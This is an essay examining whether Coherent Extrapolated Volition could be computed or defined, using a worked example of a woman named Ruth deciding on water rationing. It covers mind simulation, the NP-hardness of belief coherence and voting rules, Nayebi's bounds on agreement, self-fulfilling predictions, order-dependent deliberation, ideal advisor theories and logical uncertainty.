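If the system has enough computing power to run the detailed model, the resulting copy of Ruth, which thinks as she thinks and is upset by what would upset her, may itself be someone who can suffer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses the computing power of a brain as a benchmark for how many digital minds might exist. By that benchmark, a computer that runs Ruth's deliberation in real time has enough power for one human-level mind, but that doesn't make it a mind. Estimates of the computing power required can't show whether it is one, because Carlsmith deals only with inputs and outputs, and Sandberg and Bostrom treat whether a working emulation would have experiences as a separate, philosophical question.

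If the simulated copies are people, simulating humanity once for a thousand years creates eight trillion years of life, including whatever grief and cruelty an accurate simulation requires. Saving the final state and copying it for each question reduces the computation but creates new people every time. After they answer, the system has to keep them running or end their lives.

Yudkowsky replies that one can predict people to some extent without creating them, as everyone does when imagining how a friend would react. He accepts that a ban on sentient simulations may limit how accurately the system can predict individuals. Humanity's collective volition might still be tractable, because the system might predict some points of agreement in a population much more reliably than it could predict one person. He thinks that might be enough for "emergency first aid", a limited set of measures that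 people's possible volitions mostly agree on.

He also worried that the ban could introduce systematic bias. He didn't say how, but it could easily happen if simulating feelings takes more detail than simulating arguments. A model too simple to feel anything might reproduce the friend's argument about who will be born in the valley, but not the unease that made Ruth keep thinking about it. Its results would be skewed towards free pumping for everyone like Ruth, so averaging over more people wouldn't correct the mistake.

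The ban might even stop the extrapolation from starting. Before the system simulates anyone, it has to determine which simulations would be sentient. That is one of the questions people would most want to consider at length, and Yudkowsky feared that the ban could prevent the system from working out their answer. He had no solution in 2004 and told readers to ask him again in a year.

### Predicting without running

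A shortcut would avoid both the long computation and the moral problem. Nobody needs to add up the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total at once. There may be a similar way to find out how a deliberation ends.

The brain estimates don't rule out a shortcut. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not the minimum needed. But he also reports that Christiano expected the brain to perform some tasks about as efficiently as possible, using most of its resources. Carlsmith didn't investigate this, and nobody has shown that moral reflection is one of those tasks. Whether a shortcut could work for every moral question is partly a matter for complexity theory.

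Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following its atoms, because the small-scale behaviour is largely separate from the large-scale behaviour. In a turbulent fluid the scales don't separate, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that predicting the large movements then requires simulating the small ones. Deliberation probably includes both kinds of case. It's hard to imagine a conversation that would lead Ruth to approve of torture, so a crude model is enough for that question. Her vote on the water depended on one argument and how she felt about it afterwards, so predicting it would probably require a more detailed model.

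The obvious shortcut today is to train a language model on what Ruth has written. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss a model trained on someone's diary, which could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. They expect it to fail in unfamiliar situations, since a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make one up, whereas a faithful emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

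This argument is not based on an experiment, and it may underrate a model that has also learned from millions of other people's writing how people change their minds. But idealised deliberation takes Ruth far from anything she has written, and the model still has to predict her views correctly. Researchers could test the model over short periods by having it predict her opinions a year ahead and then waiting a year, but they could not do this for the thousand-year deliberation.

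Yudkowsky didn't think the system would need that much detail. He thought that if CEV only has to find a few emergency measures that almost any version of humanity would accept, even guesses from crude models of present-day people might get some of them right. He was less hopeful about predicting individuals. He called it impossible, for example, to predict that you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane in five years' time, though he added that he might have missed an obvious shortcut.

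## What complexity theory says about moral judgement

A system might be able to work out where Ruth's deliberation ends without following every step. Philosophers often describe moral reflection as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's term for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. If Ruth is doing this, a system that knows all her beliefs could skip the year of thought and look directly for the principles and judgements that fit together best. The difficulty of that search is a topic for complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem requires.

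*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines the search for coherent beliefs as an exact problem. Some pairs of beliefs support each other and other pairs conflict. A person must accept or reject each belief. Accepting both beliefs or rejecting both satisfies a supporting link, and accepting only one satisfies a conflicting link. Each link can have a weight, and the most coherent division into accepted and rejected beliefs is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total weight. "Coherence" here means fit among one person's beliefs, whereas in CEV it means agreement among many people's volitions.

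### Four beliefs about water

Suppose Ruth is considering four beliefs:

- *Someone*: an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off.
- *Whoever*: it is wrong to cause misery, whoever the miserable people turn out to be.
- *Valley*: it would be wrong to let the valley run dry.
- *Well*: it would be wrong to poison a neighbour's well.

*Someone* conflicts with *Whoever*. It also conflicts with *Valley*, because of the friend's argument that free pumping makes none of the valley's later inhabitants worse off. *Whoever* supports *Valley*, and both principles support *Well*. These five links all have the same weight for now. Ruth can't satisfy all five, because the two principles conflict with each other but both support *Well*.

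Nothing would make Ruth give up *Well*, so she accepts it and has eight ways to treat the other three.

| *Someone* | *Whoever* | *Valley* | Links satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | accept | 3 |
| accept | accept | reject | 3 |
| reject | accept | accept | 4 |
| reject | accept | reject | 2 |
| accept | reject | accept | 2 |
| accept | reject | reject | 4 |
| reject | reject | accept | 1 |
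| reject | reject | reject | 1 |

Two divisions tie for first place. In one, Ruth thinks it would be wrong to let the valley run dry, so she votes to ration. In the other, she sees nothing wrong with it and can vote for free pumping. If it then occurs to her that draining the valley is like poisoning a well, since both leave people with nothing to drink, this adds a supporting link between *Valley* and *Well*. The division that favours rationing now satisfies five links out of six, while the other still satisfies four, so this one analogy leads her to vote for rationing.

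Ruth rejects *Well* in eight more divisions. Each reverses every entry in one of the divisions above and gets the same score, because reversing every entry leaves the same links satisfied. Van Rooij and Wright object in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* that opposite sets of beliefs can therefore both be maximally coherent, which would make Ruth as justified in believing something as in denying it. Holding *Well* fixed avoids this, but coherence alone gives no reason to do so.

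Ruth could save work by starting from *Well* and taking the other beliefs one at a time, accepting each only if that satisfies more links than rejecting it does. If she considers *Whoever* first, she accepts it, rejects *Someone*, accepts *Valley* and votes to ration. If she considers *Someone* first, she accepts it and rejects *Whoever* and *Valley*. Thagard and Verbeurgt discuss a similar method and warn that its results depend heavily on the order. They think it may still describe how people with limited memory and attention reason.

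### Why a longer list is harder

There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n beliefs into accepted and rejected. Four beliefs have 16 divisions, ten have 1,024, and a hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ divisions a second would need about 40,000 years to check every division of a hundred beliefs. Thagard and Verbeurgt think each person has thousands or millions of beliefs.

A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. If Ruth could satisfy every link at once, she could find the best division quickly by accepting one belief and following the links from it to the others. The problem gets hard when some links have to fail, because giving up one changes which others she can keep.

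Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³ for a problem of size n. NP is a class of problems, such as Sudoku, for which a fast method can check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

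Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard. When every link is a conflict, the task is the same as MAX CUT, an NP-hard problem that resembles dividing the people of a town between two halls to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. So a fast method that always found the most coherent beliefs could also be used to solve MAX CUT, and every problem in NP, quickly.

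This result describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so individual instances can still be tractable. Ruth's four beliefs, for example, took one small table to work through.

### Ethical theories and voting rules

Someone who rejects reflective equilibrium will still face hard problems. *On the computational complexity of action evaluations* expresses each of three ethical theories as a condition that an act must satisfy, then compares how long the conditions take to check. By this measure, hedonism, which is about pleasure, is less complex than consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and deontologism, which judges them by duties. The last two are equally complex. How much this reveals about the theories depends on whether the conditions capture them. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) asks which kinds of moral machine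 are possible given what computers can do.

Suppose the groundwater board has voted to ration water among 60 farms. Each farm needs a certain amount to survive and does a certain amount of good if it survives. A consequentialist on the board would want to choose the farms that together do the most good without exceeding the ration. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and there are 2⁶⁰ sets of farms, about 10¹⁸. But if the board measures water in whole units and has 10,000 of them to give out, a standard method finds the best set in about 600,000 steps by building a table of the most good the board can do with each amount of water. The problem stays hard only when the quantities are so large or so precise that the table becomes enormous.

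CEV also has to combine what different people want, and some ways of doing this are NP-hard too. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to find the winner under two voting rules. John Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' own rankings, counting one disagreement each time a voter puts a pair of options the other way round. Under the rule of Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, the winner is the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the voters' lists to beat every other option head to head.

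The hard part of Kemeny's rule is finding the best overall ranking. Five water policies can be ranked in only 120 ways, but 100 policies can be ranked in about 10¹⁵⁸. The number of voters adds little difficulty, because a computer can go through eight billion people's rankings once and record how many prefer each option to each other option. CEV doesn't require either rule, however. Yudkowsky wants to take account of how strong and settled people's wishes are, which ranked lists leave out, and he never specified an exact formula whose complexity anyone could analyse.

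### The cost of reaching agreement

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and capable AI agents would take to coordinate. In the version he published as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), there are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. An objective is a function that gives each possible state a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the real one. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective, the scores any two agents expect differ by at most ε, with a probability of more than 1 − δ.

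Nayebi proves that there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any way of communicating requires, up to a constant factor, at least

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The minimum grows more slowly with precision, since each tenfold reduction in ε adds the same number of bits.

The agents in this theorem are perfect Bayesians with unlimited computing power. They communicate without noise or deception, and each knows how the others' information is structured, though they may start with different beliefs. Nayebi chooses such capable agents because, he argues, if agreement is hard even for them, it can only be harder for agents who reason imperfectly or misreport what they think.

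*From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this work, applies the result to CEV by name. The formula supports calling CEV intractable only if M is enormous. Nayebi points out that we usually need the AIs to agree with us, not with each other, which reduces the N² to N. With 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, the formula then gives about 6,600 bits per person, which is less than a kilobyte. This is only a minimum and leaves out the constant, but it doesn't look prohibitive. Nayebi's worst case has a separate objective for every state of the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts define a state, that means 2¹⁰⁰ objectives. The theorem doesn't settle whether human values are like this or whether a few thousand concerns generate most of them, which is an empirical question.

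The model also differs from CEV. Each objective gives a state the same score whoever is judging, so the agents disagree only because they have different beliefs about the state. If two people had the same beliefs but different values, someone would have to redescribe their dispute as one about facts before the theorem applied to it. CEV also doesn't require people to agree about everything.

The assumption that the system already knows everyone's preferences weakens the result further, because the system then starts with much of the information it needs. A commenter on Nayebi's summary suggested similarly that language models might learn most of what there is to know about human values from their training data, and then need only a short pointer to the right part of what they had learned. Nayebi replied that the lower bound applies at whatever stage the system acquires the bits. The commenter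 agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to acquire than others. Both seem right. The theorem sets a minimum on the information required, and a system with a complete readout of everyone's brain already has a great deal of information.

Nayebi's results for agents with limited computing power are closer to Ruth's problem. These agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and they need about 1/ν samples to notice a difference that has probability ν. He constructs a case with D states in which the difference has a probability of about e⁻ᴰ, so the agents need about eᴰ samples. With 100 states, that is more than 10⁴³ samples. This is an obstacle for any system that has to get very rare situations right, but the result applies only to agents that sample in this way.

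He also calculates that two such agents with one objective and very loose tolerances could need far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper bound for one procedure, so a better procedure might need far fewer. Even an upper bound that complexity theorists would call fast can be useless in practice. For agents with unlimited computing power, Nayebi's guarantee of agreement includes a term that grows as N⁷, which is about 2 × 10⁶⁹ for eight billion people.

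### Predicting people who hear the prediction

Some questions about what people would want have no consistent answer, so more computing power wouldn't help answer them. For example, if people had all the information the system has, they would also know its predictions about them, which might change their minds.

Suppose Ruth's colleague Carl always votes against what he is told he will do. If the system tells him that he will vote to ration, he votes for free pumping, and vice versa, so any prediction it tells him will be wrong. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of muddle, in which someone would not want a banana tomorrow if they got one, but would complain indignantly if they didn't.

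The simplest response is to hide the prediction from Carl. The system can then predict his vote correctly. But he no longer knows everything the system knows, so the designers have to write an exception into the definition. They also have to stop him from working out the prediction himself. In Christiano's 2012 definition, Carl could run a copy of the AI on the unlimited computer. If that copy predicts him by simulating him exactly, it has to simulate him running another copy, which simulates him again, and the process never finishes.

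Another response is to look for a prediction that remains true after Carl hears it, which mathematicians call a fixed point. The system announces a probability p that Carl will vote to ration, and r(p) is the probability that he does so after hearing it. The system needs a p for which

r(p) = p.

If Carl's response changes smoothly with p, such a number always exists. If he is a mild contrarian with r(p) = 1 − p, the fixed point is ½, because he is equally likely to vote either way when told that he is. But if he always votes for free pumping when p is above ½ and always votes to ration otherwise, there is no fixed point, because his response jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling p.

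A fixed point may also be useless. The mild contrarian's prediction is accurate, but it doesn't tell the board what he wants. Someone who goes along with any prediction is a worse problem, because "you will vote to ration" and "you will vote for free pumping" would each come true if the system announced it. The system must then choose which to announce, and the vote reflects its choice more than the voter's. Large groups are easier in one respect. Because people differ in how stubborn they are, the group's overall vote may change gradually with the prediction even if each person switches abruptly.

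The same circle appears even if nobody hears the prediction, because the system acts on it. If the system predicts that people would want the valley's water rationed and then rations it, Ruth will grow old under rationing and come to want different things than she would have if she had watched the wells run dry. Yudkowsky recognised in 2004 that CEV looks ahead to what people will later value, while its own output is one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still working out an order of evaluation that would avoid an infinite recursion.

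The designers could also hide the prediction by having the system extrapolate a history in which it never acts. The system would then predict what people would want if they had never lived with it, and living with it might change what they want. This matters more for some questions than for others. Ruth would condemn torture whatever anyone predicted and whatever the system did about the water, so the circularity doesn't affect her judgement on that question.

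### Typical cases and approximate answers

If computer scientists are right that NP-hard problems have no fast exact methods, no method can quickly find the best division for every possible set of beliefs. But Ruth only needs a method that works on her own beliefs, and nobody chose those to make the problem hard. If most of her beliefs are linked to only a few others, or if most of the conflicts are easy to resolve, the best division may be easy to find.

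Thagard and Verbeurgt report encouraging results. They represent each belief as a unit in a neural network, let supporting beliefs activate each other and conflicting beliefs suppress each other, and wait for the network to settle. They ran one of their programs on more than a dozen cases from the history of science and from law, some with more than 150 propositions. The networks always settled within 200 rounds of updating, and larger ones did not take longer. Researchers can judge whether a program's conclusion about a scientific controversy is sensible because they know how most of these controversies ended, but they have no record of how idealised deliberation ends.

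The networks are not guaranteed to find the best division. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore adapted a method for MAX CUT that guarantees, on average, at least 87.8% of the best possible score. In their tests, it gave the same results as the networks except where divisions tied.

That guarantee applies to the total score, but the board needs Ruth's vote. With the analogy included, rationing satisfied five links and free pumping satisfied four. Suppose her four beliefs belong to a much larger set, with another 995 links that she can satisfy whichever way she votes. The totals are then 1,000 and 999, so a method could achieve 99.9% of the maximum and still get her vote wrong. Approximation works best for convictions like her condemnation of torture, where the wrong answer would break a great many links at once.

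Van Rooij and Wright argue that if finding the most coherent set of beliefs is NP-hard, human minds can't do it in every possible case. Either people aren't maximising coherence, or their actual beliefs have some special property that makes the problem easy, and the theory's defenders need to explain what that property is. A good approximation doesn't save the claim that people maximise coherence, they argue, because wherever the approximation differs from the exact maximum, people can't be computing both.

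CEV could define Ruth's verdict as the most coherent set of beliefs she could hold, but the system would then face an NP-hard problem that Ruth herself may never solve. If the verdict is instead what she would actually settle on, the system has to predict her, including any mistakes she would never notice.

### What a finite person can leave unsolved

Ruth's brain performs roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a thousand years, and nothing she does in that time can take more computation than that, however hard the questions she considers. If she used every operation to check a different division, she couldn't get through all the divisions of 85 beliefs. She would have to stop somewhere and accept an answer that seemed good enough. So NP-hardness can't make a finite person's verdict take more computation than simulating that person, though the simulation may already take too much.

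The problem becomes hard again when a definition requires something no person could do, such as having "considered all the arguments". A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³⁰ strings of 100 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody knows a quick way to find every one that would change Ruth's mind. Finding a persuasive argument wouldn't be enough, since there might be a good reply to it, and a good answer to that reply. Some researchers hope that debates between AIs could settle such questions with far less searching.

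Christiano's unlimited computer has a similar effect, although his definition doesn't mention "all arguments". Ruth could use it to check every division of a hundred beliefs, or of a million, and base her vote on the result. Her own thinking would still be finite, but her verdict could depend on a computation that no real machine will finish. By contrast, the delegates in his later definition can base their judgements only on what they and their machines have had time to work out.

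## When deliberation has no single outcome

A question can have an answer that no real machine could compute, as with the best division of a million beliefs. Other questions may have no answer at all. Ruth might be able to reflect for a year in several equally good ways, some of which would lead her to ration the water and others to allow free pumping. If so, there is no single verdict she would reach.

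A system that pursued CEV could easily confuse a verdict it doesn't know with one that is indeterminate. Suppose it gives a 50% probability that Ruth's verdict is to ration. The designers may have defined the verdict as the output of one particular program, which the system can't run, and its evidence about that output may be evenly balanced. In that case the system doesn't know the verdict, but with a much faster computer it could run the program and move to 0% or 100%. Or the designers may have defined the verdict as what she would conclude "after careful reflection", when a thousand programs fit that description equally well and half of them end in rationing. The verdict is then indeterminate, and more computation can't settle it, because running all thousand programs would only confirm that they split evenly.

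On a real computer, it may be hard to tell whether deliberation has no single outcome or has one that is hard to compute. If simplified simulations of Ruth's year produce different verdicts, the verdict may be indeterminate, or each simplification may have introduced a different error. A probability that stays near 50% as the system computes for longer is also weak evidence of indeterminacy, since a hard computation can provide no information about its result until the last step.

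Designers can always remove the indeterminacy by choosing one program, as Christiano did. But if that program is no better than the other 999, the result reflects the designers' choice as much as it reflects Ruth.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky had three words for what can make an extrapolation doubtful, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is present when several outcomes are possible and probable. You might, for example, have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

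*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained. It is medium if he would need long education and argument before the point seemed obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of his own plan to kill Steve at medium distance. At long distance, Fred would find his own volition incomprehensible. A volition can be distant without any spread if Fred would certainly end up wanting something he can't now understand.

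Taking account of someone's wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread, the unpredictability of their extrapolated volition. It can increase spread if they haven't decided what kind of person to become, because that uncertainty may affect millions of later choices. It can reduce spread if becoming better would make a choice more predictable. For example, someone torn between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

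Yudkowsky allows the 30% in the banana example to come from any of three sources, which have little in common.

| Source of the 30% | Is there already an answer? | What would change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A chance event at the quantum scale | No | Waiting for the event |
| A fact the system doesn't know | Yes | Finding out the fact |
| A computation too large to run | Yes | Running the computation |

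The term "spread" covers cases that call for different responses from the system. Yudkowsky wants CEV to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and wait for people to decide. This is sensible if people really haven't settled the matter. But if a verdict exists and is intractable to compute, waiting means that people decide without the benefit of the deliberation that CEV was supposed to give them. The opposite mistake is to keep computing when there is no verdict to find. The distinction matters less to a system that has to act today with the computing power it has, which may be why Yudkowsky didn't draw it.

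The thousand programs don't fit any row of the table. Ruth's year of idealised reflection will never happen, so no future event will settle how it would have gone. The definition also leaves out the details that a computation would need.

### One person, many advisors

Philosophers debated idealised selves well before CEV. On a full-information account, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and all the ways her life could go. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called this informed self the Ideal Advisor. She is an advisor because what she wants for herself may differ from what she would recommend to the less informed person. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, but could still advise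 her to do so.

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer crazy88 and a co-author, applied his objections to CEV. One objection is that people's outlooks change. An advisor extrapolated from Ruth in January may disagree with one extrapolated from Ruth in June, and picking either seems arbitrary.

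Sobel also claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unfit to judge another. An advisor who lived Ruth's possible lives one after another would see the later ones through habits formed in the earlier ones. Wiping the advisor's memory after each life would prevent this, but she would need all the memories back to compare the lives. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and Sobel thinks the process might drive her mad.

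Yudkowsky evidently wrote a comment on the post denying that living a life makes someone its best judge. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want his volition to treat that as a reason to give him any. He accepts that conflicting advisors have been on CEV's to-do list since the start, and adds that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model. This treats the conflict as a problem of computing power, but a system that modelled every version of Ruth perfectly would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed.

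Rosati doubts that a single advisor could tell someone which life to choose. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness", as Norlin (1995) puts it in a review of Rosati's paper, means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An advisor who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own left to prefer one. Rosati also asks why the advice should matter to the person who receives it. If Ruth lacked empathy and her advisor had to acquire it, Ruth might not care what the advisor wanted for her.

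Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He suggests Rosati might accept a weaker account, in which people know everything they are capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify people with their present motives and so can't help them decide who to become. Beaulieu answers in his 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that people's ideals are among their motives.

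Even if an advisor is possible, there may be many equally good ones. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) looks for something that could single out the right procedure for idealising a person. Full information isn't enough, because Ruth could know every fact and still have to weigh fairness against her neighbours' livelihoods. The procedure could be chosen by her present attitudes, but she may be torn about procedures too, and if her present attitudes settled the matter, she could never be wrong about it. Choosing it by her idealised attitudes is circular and would let too many procedures pass. Even brainwashing Ruth into caring only about paperclips would pass if it left her grateful for the treatment. CEV faces this problem because it is defined as extrapolating people's volitions in the way they would wish.

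One can accept all this without being troubled. A commenter on Gwern's outline of Sobel's paper, *Against utilitarianism*, points out that a good definition of baldness shouldn't call one head bald and another not bald when they differ by only a few hairs. Likewise, if Ruth's informed selves disagree about which of two lives is better for her, perhaps the lives can't be ranked. That seems a reasonable view of careers, but it is less comfortable when the board has to vote.

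### The same arguments in a different order

Ruth's deliberation can branch even within a single life. In Carlsmith's example, you fall in with a new doctor called Suzy, a fan of Stoic philosophy and cryptocurrency. You follow her to Delaware, and soon you are reading Seneca and have libertarian friends. Even if an idealised version of you eventually read every book and met everyone, its final values might still depend on the order.

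If every argument had a fixed weight, order wouldn't matter, because numbers give the same total in any order. It matters when an argument's effect depends on what the listener already thinks. Suppose Ruth starts out undecided and hears three arguments:

- *Births*: her friend's argument about who will be born (4 points for free pumping).
- *Well*: draining the valley is like poisoning a well (5 points for rationing).
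- *Farms*: rationing will ruin neighbours she knows, while the harm from pumping is two generations away (2 points for free pumping).

She gives an argument full weight if she is undecided or already leans towards its conclusion, and half weight if she leans against it. In the table, positive numbers represent support for rationing.

| Heard | One order | Her leaning | Another order | Her leaning |
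|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *Births* | −4 | *Well* | +5 |
| Second | *Well* | −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 | *Births* | 5 − 2 = +3 |
| Third | *Farms* | −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 | *Farms* | 3 − 1 = +2 |

Ruth votes for free pumping in one order and for rationing in the other, although she hears the same arguments and applies the same rule to them. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with *Well* lead to rationing and the other four lead to free pumping.

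Halving the weight of unwelcome arguments is arguably a bias that idealisation should remove, and Ruth might agree. With full weights, her leaning is −1 in every order, and she votes for free pumping. But order can matter even without such a bias, because she may judge a new argument by what she has come to believe. If *Births* convinces her that a wrong needs a victim, she can reasonably object that a poisoned neighbour is a victim and people who would otherwise never have existed are not. If *Well* has already convinced her that misery matters whoever suffers it, she can just as reasonably dismiss *Births* as a clever evasion.

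It is also hard to say which verdict a biased order would lead Ruth away from. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted by a commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, compares idealising a person to charging the batteries of a watch. We charge them because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, accuracy would give us no reason to charge them. Similarly, if Ruth's deliberation makes a verdict right, there is no independently right verdict that she could miss by deliberating in one order rather than another. The designers can still rule out orders that Ruth would reject, but she may not object to several that lead to different verdicts.

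### Averaging, agreeing or choosing

One response is to average over the orders, which in the example gives Ruth a leaning of about −1.3, in favour of free pumping. But this weights all six orders equally, and nothing about Ruth requires that. If the orders that begin with *Well* carried more than 60% of the weight, the average would favour rationing.

Bostrom's parliamentary model is a more elaborate way to combine the outcomes. Several versions of Ruth, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, vote and trade with each other. crazy88 and the co-author think this may be inadequate as a definition of what is good for someone but more plausible as a way to learn about it. They warn that the choice of members matters, because if most of the lives Ruth could lead would drive her insane, insane members would control a parliament chosen at random.

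The system could instead act only on conclusions that every order leads to. This avoids choosing weights, and Ruth's condemnation of torture would easily qualify, though her vote on the water wouldn't. Leaving that vote undecided isn't neutral, because the farmers go on pumping until the board stops them. Complete agreement is also much harder to check than an average. Twenty arguments can come in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A random sample of 2,700 would estimate the share that lead to rationing to within 2.5 percentage points, 99 times out of 100. But if all 2,700 agreed, the system could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.11% of orders disagreed, which could still be more than 10¹⁵ orders. It would have to accept agreement among nearly all orders, and someone would have to choose the threshold.

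Or Ruth could choose the order herself. If she knows where each order leads, choosing one amounts to choosing how to vote, which is the question the system was meant to answer. If she doesn't know, her choice may depend on which arguments she has already heard.

Handing the question back to Ruth may be right if it has no answer yet. Carlsmith would let her treat the six outcomes as advice she is free to reject, because he thinks people have to create their values partly by choosing. Yudkowsky comes close to this in his 2004 essay. He thought it quite unlikely that one grand theory would settle morality for everyone, so people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision", and couldn't learn it in advance from their volitions. Ruth would at least choose with more information than she had in January, since she would know that the arguments alone don't settle the question.

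### How much agreement would be left

Defenders of CEV can accept a good deal of indeterminacy because they want action only where people's extrapolations agree. According to Arbital, if the extrapolations agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should think again.

Arbital also argues that one can help people with inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the helper explains this, the helper can let them pick their own toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

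Carlsmith accepts part of this. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, even if they disagreed about much else.

But agreement of this kind may last only while the idealised selves remain fairly like us. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that compute something the present Carlsmith has no concept for, and thinks it would be a ridiculous mistake to make a world of happy puppies instead. Another galaxy-brained version that had learned things in a different order might want something equally strange and quite different. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's argument that the limitations full information removes play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value things as we do, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.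 Ruth and her neighbours may agree about a great deal partly because they all get hungry, tire of arguing and expect to die, so an extrapolation that removes these shared limitations may also remove their agreement.

Extrapolation could also reduce disagreement, since some disagreements rest on factual mistakes and would disappear once everyone knew more. Nobody has extrapolated anyone far enough to find out whether it would reduce disagreement more than it increased it. Arbital's advice to rethink a definition that yields no agreement makes this harder to settle, because designers could keep changing the definition until agreement appeared. Arbital itself warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

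The designers could preserve more agreement by extrapolating less far, but they would also preserve the mistakes that people share. After only a little more thought, for example, most ancient Greeks would probably still have agreed that a glorious death in battle was desirable.

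## Assigning probabilities to a verdict that cannot be computed

When a deliberation has one outcome but no system can run it, a system that pursues CEV can still try to estimate that outcome. Yudkowsky wanted designers to pose the question so that "simple Bayesian intelligence suffices" to approximate the answer. As in the earlier example, the system might assign 99% confidence to the claim that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition.

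Yudkowsky's system may be unsure of a verdict only because it hasn't finished the calculation, whereas a pollster might report a probability because she has asked only some of the voters.

### Where Bayesian reasoning breaks down

Let V be the statement that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% agreement, and let D be the complete record of people's preferences and the definition of the extrapolation. As with Ruth's vote, a perfect Bayesian that knew D would be certain whether V was true, so it couldn't give V a probability of 99%.

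Standard probability theory can't describe the calculation either. Suppose the system works for an hour and finds that everyone in Ruth's valley would end up agreeing with the proposition. Call this result E. A Bayesian updates on it with the formula

Pr(V | E) = Pr(V and E) / Pr(E).

But D already implied E, so a perfect Bayesian gave E a probability of 1 before the hour began, and the formula leaves Pr(V) unchanged. According to this theory, no amount of calculation should ever change the system's probabilities.

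Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to at least I. J. Good in 1950. Some later proposals let a reasoner ignore an implication until it has proved that implication. This allows the reasoner to assign a probability of 99% before it has a proof, but doesn't determine whether it should assign 99% or 9%.

The usual argument for the laws of probability, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, doesn't help here. A bookie who had somehow run Ruth's deliberation could take money from anyone who was less than certain of her vote, however sensible their doubts. Only someone who knew every consequence of what they knew would be safe from every bookie. A reasoner with limited computing power can at most hope to be safe from bookies whose computing power is also limited.

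### The size of a number and its last digit

Even a very accurate estimate of a number can leave simple questions about it open. For the number of primes below x = 2^(2¹⁰⁰), the formula x/ln x gets roughly the first 30 of about 4 × 10²⁹ digits right. Whether the number is odd depends on its last digit, which the formula can't determine. Without some other way to find out, a sensible reasoner would keep the probability that it is odd at 50%.

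Whether the answer survives small changes matters more than whether the question asks for a quantity or a yes or no. "Are there more primes than square numbers below x?" is a yes-or-no question, but it is easy because there are only about √x squares. There would still be more primes than squares if a thousand of the primes disappeared. Removing just one prime, however, would change an odd total to an even one.

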